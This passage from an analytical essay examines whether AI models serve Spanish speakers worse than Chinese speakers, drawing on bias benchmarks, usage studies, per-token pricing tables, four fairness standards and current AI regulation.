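Spanish has tests of its own for a related problem, whether models apply stereotypes to people. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, wrote 4,156 prompts around Latin American sayings about gender, race, class and migrants. A prompt might describe two people and ask which one is lazy. If it gives no evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The size of the bias score is

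√((1 − accuracy)² + (F₁ − F₂)²),

where F₁ is the share of answers that are wrong in the direction of the stereotype and F₂ is the share that are wrong in the opposite direction. A model with 80 percent accuracy scores 0.20 if its errors are evenly split and 0.28 if every error follows the stereotype. The second term can never exceed the first, so the score reflects accuracy at least as much as bias.

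Robles and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing bias in English don't transfer well to Spanish. In *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a similar test for Spain that draws partly on a public survey, models also tended to choose a person when the right answer was "unknown". These results point to a risk for Spanish speakers, but neither test covers Chinese, so they don't show that the risk is greater in Spanish than in Chinese.

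### Switching to English

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analyzed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower. People rarely used a language with Copilot until models averaged about 65 percent on a general-knowledge test in that language.

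The study is descriptive, so other causes are possible. Early users in a poor country may be more likely to know English than the rest of the population. But the results for the Americas suggest that Latin Americans were not abandoning Spanish in large numbers.

*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba about the languages they use. Many people there speak Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). Two-thirds of the students said they mostly used English with AI, although most spoke the creole with family and friends. In test conversations with a chatbot, 15 percent of messages about university life were in the creole or Spanish, compared with 24 percent of messages about food and culture. That difference could be chance, and the chatbot always opened in English, which may have influenced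 the students.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8 points lower when Lin and colleagues translated cultural questions into English, which suggests that people who switch to English may get worse answers about their own culture.

Others may not use AI at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimate that the share of people using AI is 2.1 percentage points lower in countries whose main language has little data, after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. That gap is about a fifth of these countries' average of 10 percent, though it could plausibly be from 4 to 38 percent of that average. But they class China, Argentina, Bolivia and Chile as high-resource countries, so the estimate doesn't measure any disadvantage for Spanish.

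### The price of an answer

Companies that build on a model usually pay by the token, so languages that need more tokens cost more. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) calculates the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. The table converts the paper's figures to dollars and applies Serval's token counts for Chinese and Spanish to the same example. The prices are from November 2026.

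| Language | GPT-4o | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| English | $600 | $72 |
| Chinese | $756 | $68 |
| Spanish | $756 | $103 |
| Hindi | $944 | $202 |
| Odia | $3,004 | $402 |

On DeepSeek Flash, 100,000 chats cost only $35 more in Spanish than in Chinese, and a Spanish service on that model is still far cheaper than a Chinese one on GPT-4o. Odia, a language of eastern India, costs five times as much as English on both models. Santali, another Indian language, needs 13.7 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o.

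The difference can grow in long conversations, because many programs resend the whole history at every turn. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated the effect for French, with each turn adding text equivalent to 5,000 English tokens. With the same setup and his token counts for Google's Gemma 3, a Spanish conversation would pass 200,000 tokens at turn 33 and a Chinese one at turn 37. From turn 33 through turn 36, the Spanish user's input would cost 2.3 times as much as the Chinese user's.

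These figures are calculated from token counts and list prices, not taken from real bills. People who use a free chatbot or pay a flat fee don't pay the extra cost directly, though they may reach usage limits sooner. Running an open model at home doesn't avoid the extra tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) finds that Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so answers are slower and less text fits in the context window.

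### Four standards of fairness

Under the equal-accuracy standard, a model is fair if it does equally well for each group. GPT-4o passes, with gaps of only 1 or 2 points on SAGE, *CultureScope* and MultiNRC, while DeepSeek-R1 fails. But a model with a small gap can still answer poorly. On MultiNRC's cultural questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fails with a 21-point gap but gets almost three times as many Spanish questions right as GPT-4o does.

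A developer could also meet the standard by making the Chinese answers worse, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The standard is also difficult to apply because it requires equally hard questions in both languages, and the existing tests don't establish that their questions are equally hard.

Under **a minimum standard for everyone**, the gap doesn't matter as long as every group gets answers that are good enough. This avoids levelling down, but someone has to choose the minimum, and that choice can change which group looks worse served. On the BLEnD quiz, nine of the ten systems scored at least 60 percent on Singapore, seven on Taiwan and three on Ecuador. If the minimum is 50 percent, nine pass on Ecuador and eight on Taiwan. A better standard might be what local adults score or, for medical questions, a maximum rate of dangerous answers.

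Giving **priority to the worst served** means that an improvement counts for more if it goes to people who now get the worst answers. On this view, Spanish speakers have a stronger claim to improvement than Chinese speakers, but a weaker one than speakers of smaller languages. Papiamentu has roughly 300,000 speakers and Spanish 560 million. Suppose a developer can raise Spanish scores by 5 points or Papiamentu scores by 20. Multiplying points by speakers gives 2.8 billion for Spanish and 6 million for Papiamentu. A point for a Papiamentu speaker would have to count about 470 times as much as a point for a Spanish speaker to make up the difference. Someone who gives the worst served absolute priority would choose Papiamentu anyway.

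The last standard, **fair process**, concerns who decides what counts as knowledge about a culture, and a model could violate it even with equal scores. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) show what a better process might look like. They had 83 people from 15 Latin American countries suggest and rate associations between nationalities and traits. Each suggestion went into a pool for others to rate, and people mostly saw suggestions about their own or nearby countries.

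This produced 4,789 associations, but the process averaged fewer than six participants per country, and 92 percent of participants could read and write English. Many joined through an AI workshop or a hackathon, so they probably don't represent people who have never worked with AI. Outsiders also supplied 76 percent of the negative traits. SAGE does worse by this standard, since Guo and colleagues don't say which countries their Spanish experts came from.

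### The case for calling it unfair

The Chinese–Spanish gap affects a very large number of Spanish speakers, and nobody chooses their first language. Spanish speakers also wrote much of the Spanish text that developers use, but they have little say in how much of it goes into a model or what it covers. The gap may also affect schoolwork. Daepp and Slaughter found that schooling was the main use of Copilot in two-thirds of countries, so a child in Bolivia may be asking about Bolivian history for homework.

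Whether the gap is unfair also depends on its cause. Chinese and Spanish have similar shares of Common Crawl, and the developer's choices probably explain much of the large gap in DeepSeek-R1. If there were simply much less Spanish text in the world, the gap would be closer to bad luck, and it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

One defense of the gap is that a developer may serve its home market. Few people would call a Chinese newspaper unfair for covering China better than Peru, and DeepSeek's developers say that R1 is optimized for Chinese and English. This defense works well for a product aimed at Chinese users, but it is weaker if a company sells the same product in Latin America as a general assistant, because buyers there will expect it to work. It also doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4, which did much better in Chinese than in Spanish on MultiNRC. Their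 developers are American, and more than 40 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home.

Spanish speakers can choose another model, which makes DeepSeek's gap less serious than it would be if DeepSeek were the only option. But to choose well, a user who wants good answers about Ecuador needs to know how each model scores on Ecuador, and developers seldom publish that. People also can't choose the model behind their bank's customer-service bot.

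Speakers of much smaller languages are worse off than Spanish speakers. In Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, the largest base models from six families averaged 98 percent in the group of languages that includes Spanish and 65 percent in the group with the least data, where guessing would score 50 percent. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with the languages that have the least data, but that wouldn't make the Spanish gap fair. Some people in Latin America face both problems. A Quechua speaker in Bolivia, for example, may have to use Spanish with a model and then get poor answers about Bolivia.

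The claim of unfairness is strongest against a company that markets a model to Spanish speakers, knows that it does worse for them and doesn't tell them. It is much weaker against a company that states clearly which users it serves.

### What the rules require

Some recent rules cover languages but don't require developers to publish scores. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a list of the languages that a new model supports, but a developer can list Spanish without saying how well the model handles it.

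The European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The European Commission's template includes a general description of the languages in the data, which is less useful than each language's share and doesn't cover accuracy. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or school admissions. These systems' data must take account of the place where people will use them, and their instructions must, where appropriate, describe performance for specific groups. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. They wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about festivals.

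Since 2024, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has listed differences in performance between languages as a risk, but the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to publish those differences.

Without waiting for a law, developers could report scores by language and country, with margins of error and an explanation of where the questions came from. Measuring the difference between two scores near 70 percent to within 5 points takes about 650 questions per country. Twenty Spanish-speaking countries would need 13,000 questions, less than a third of the number in *CultureScope*. Running them would be cheap, and most of the money would go to paying local people to write and check them.

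Wang and Suresh's advice is even easier to follow. They say a chatbot should ask where the user is, or say which country its answer covers, when the rules depend on the country. Charging by the character instead of the token would be less helpful. It would favor Chinese even more, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than Spanish to express the same content.

Regulators could reasonably start with the uses where a wrong answer does the most damage, such as health, benefits and schooling, and require companies to provide test results for the languages and countries where they sell their products. Governments also have influence as customers. Peru's education ministry, for example, could ask for scores on questions about Peru before it buys an AI tutor for its schools.
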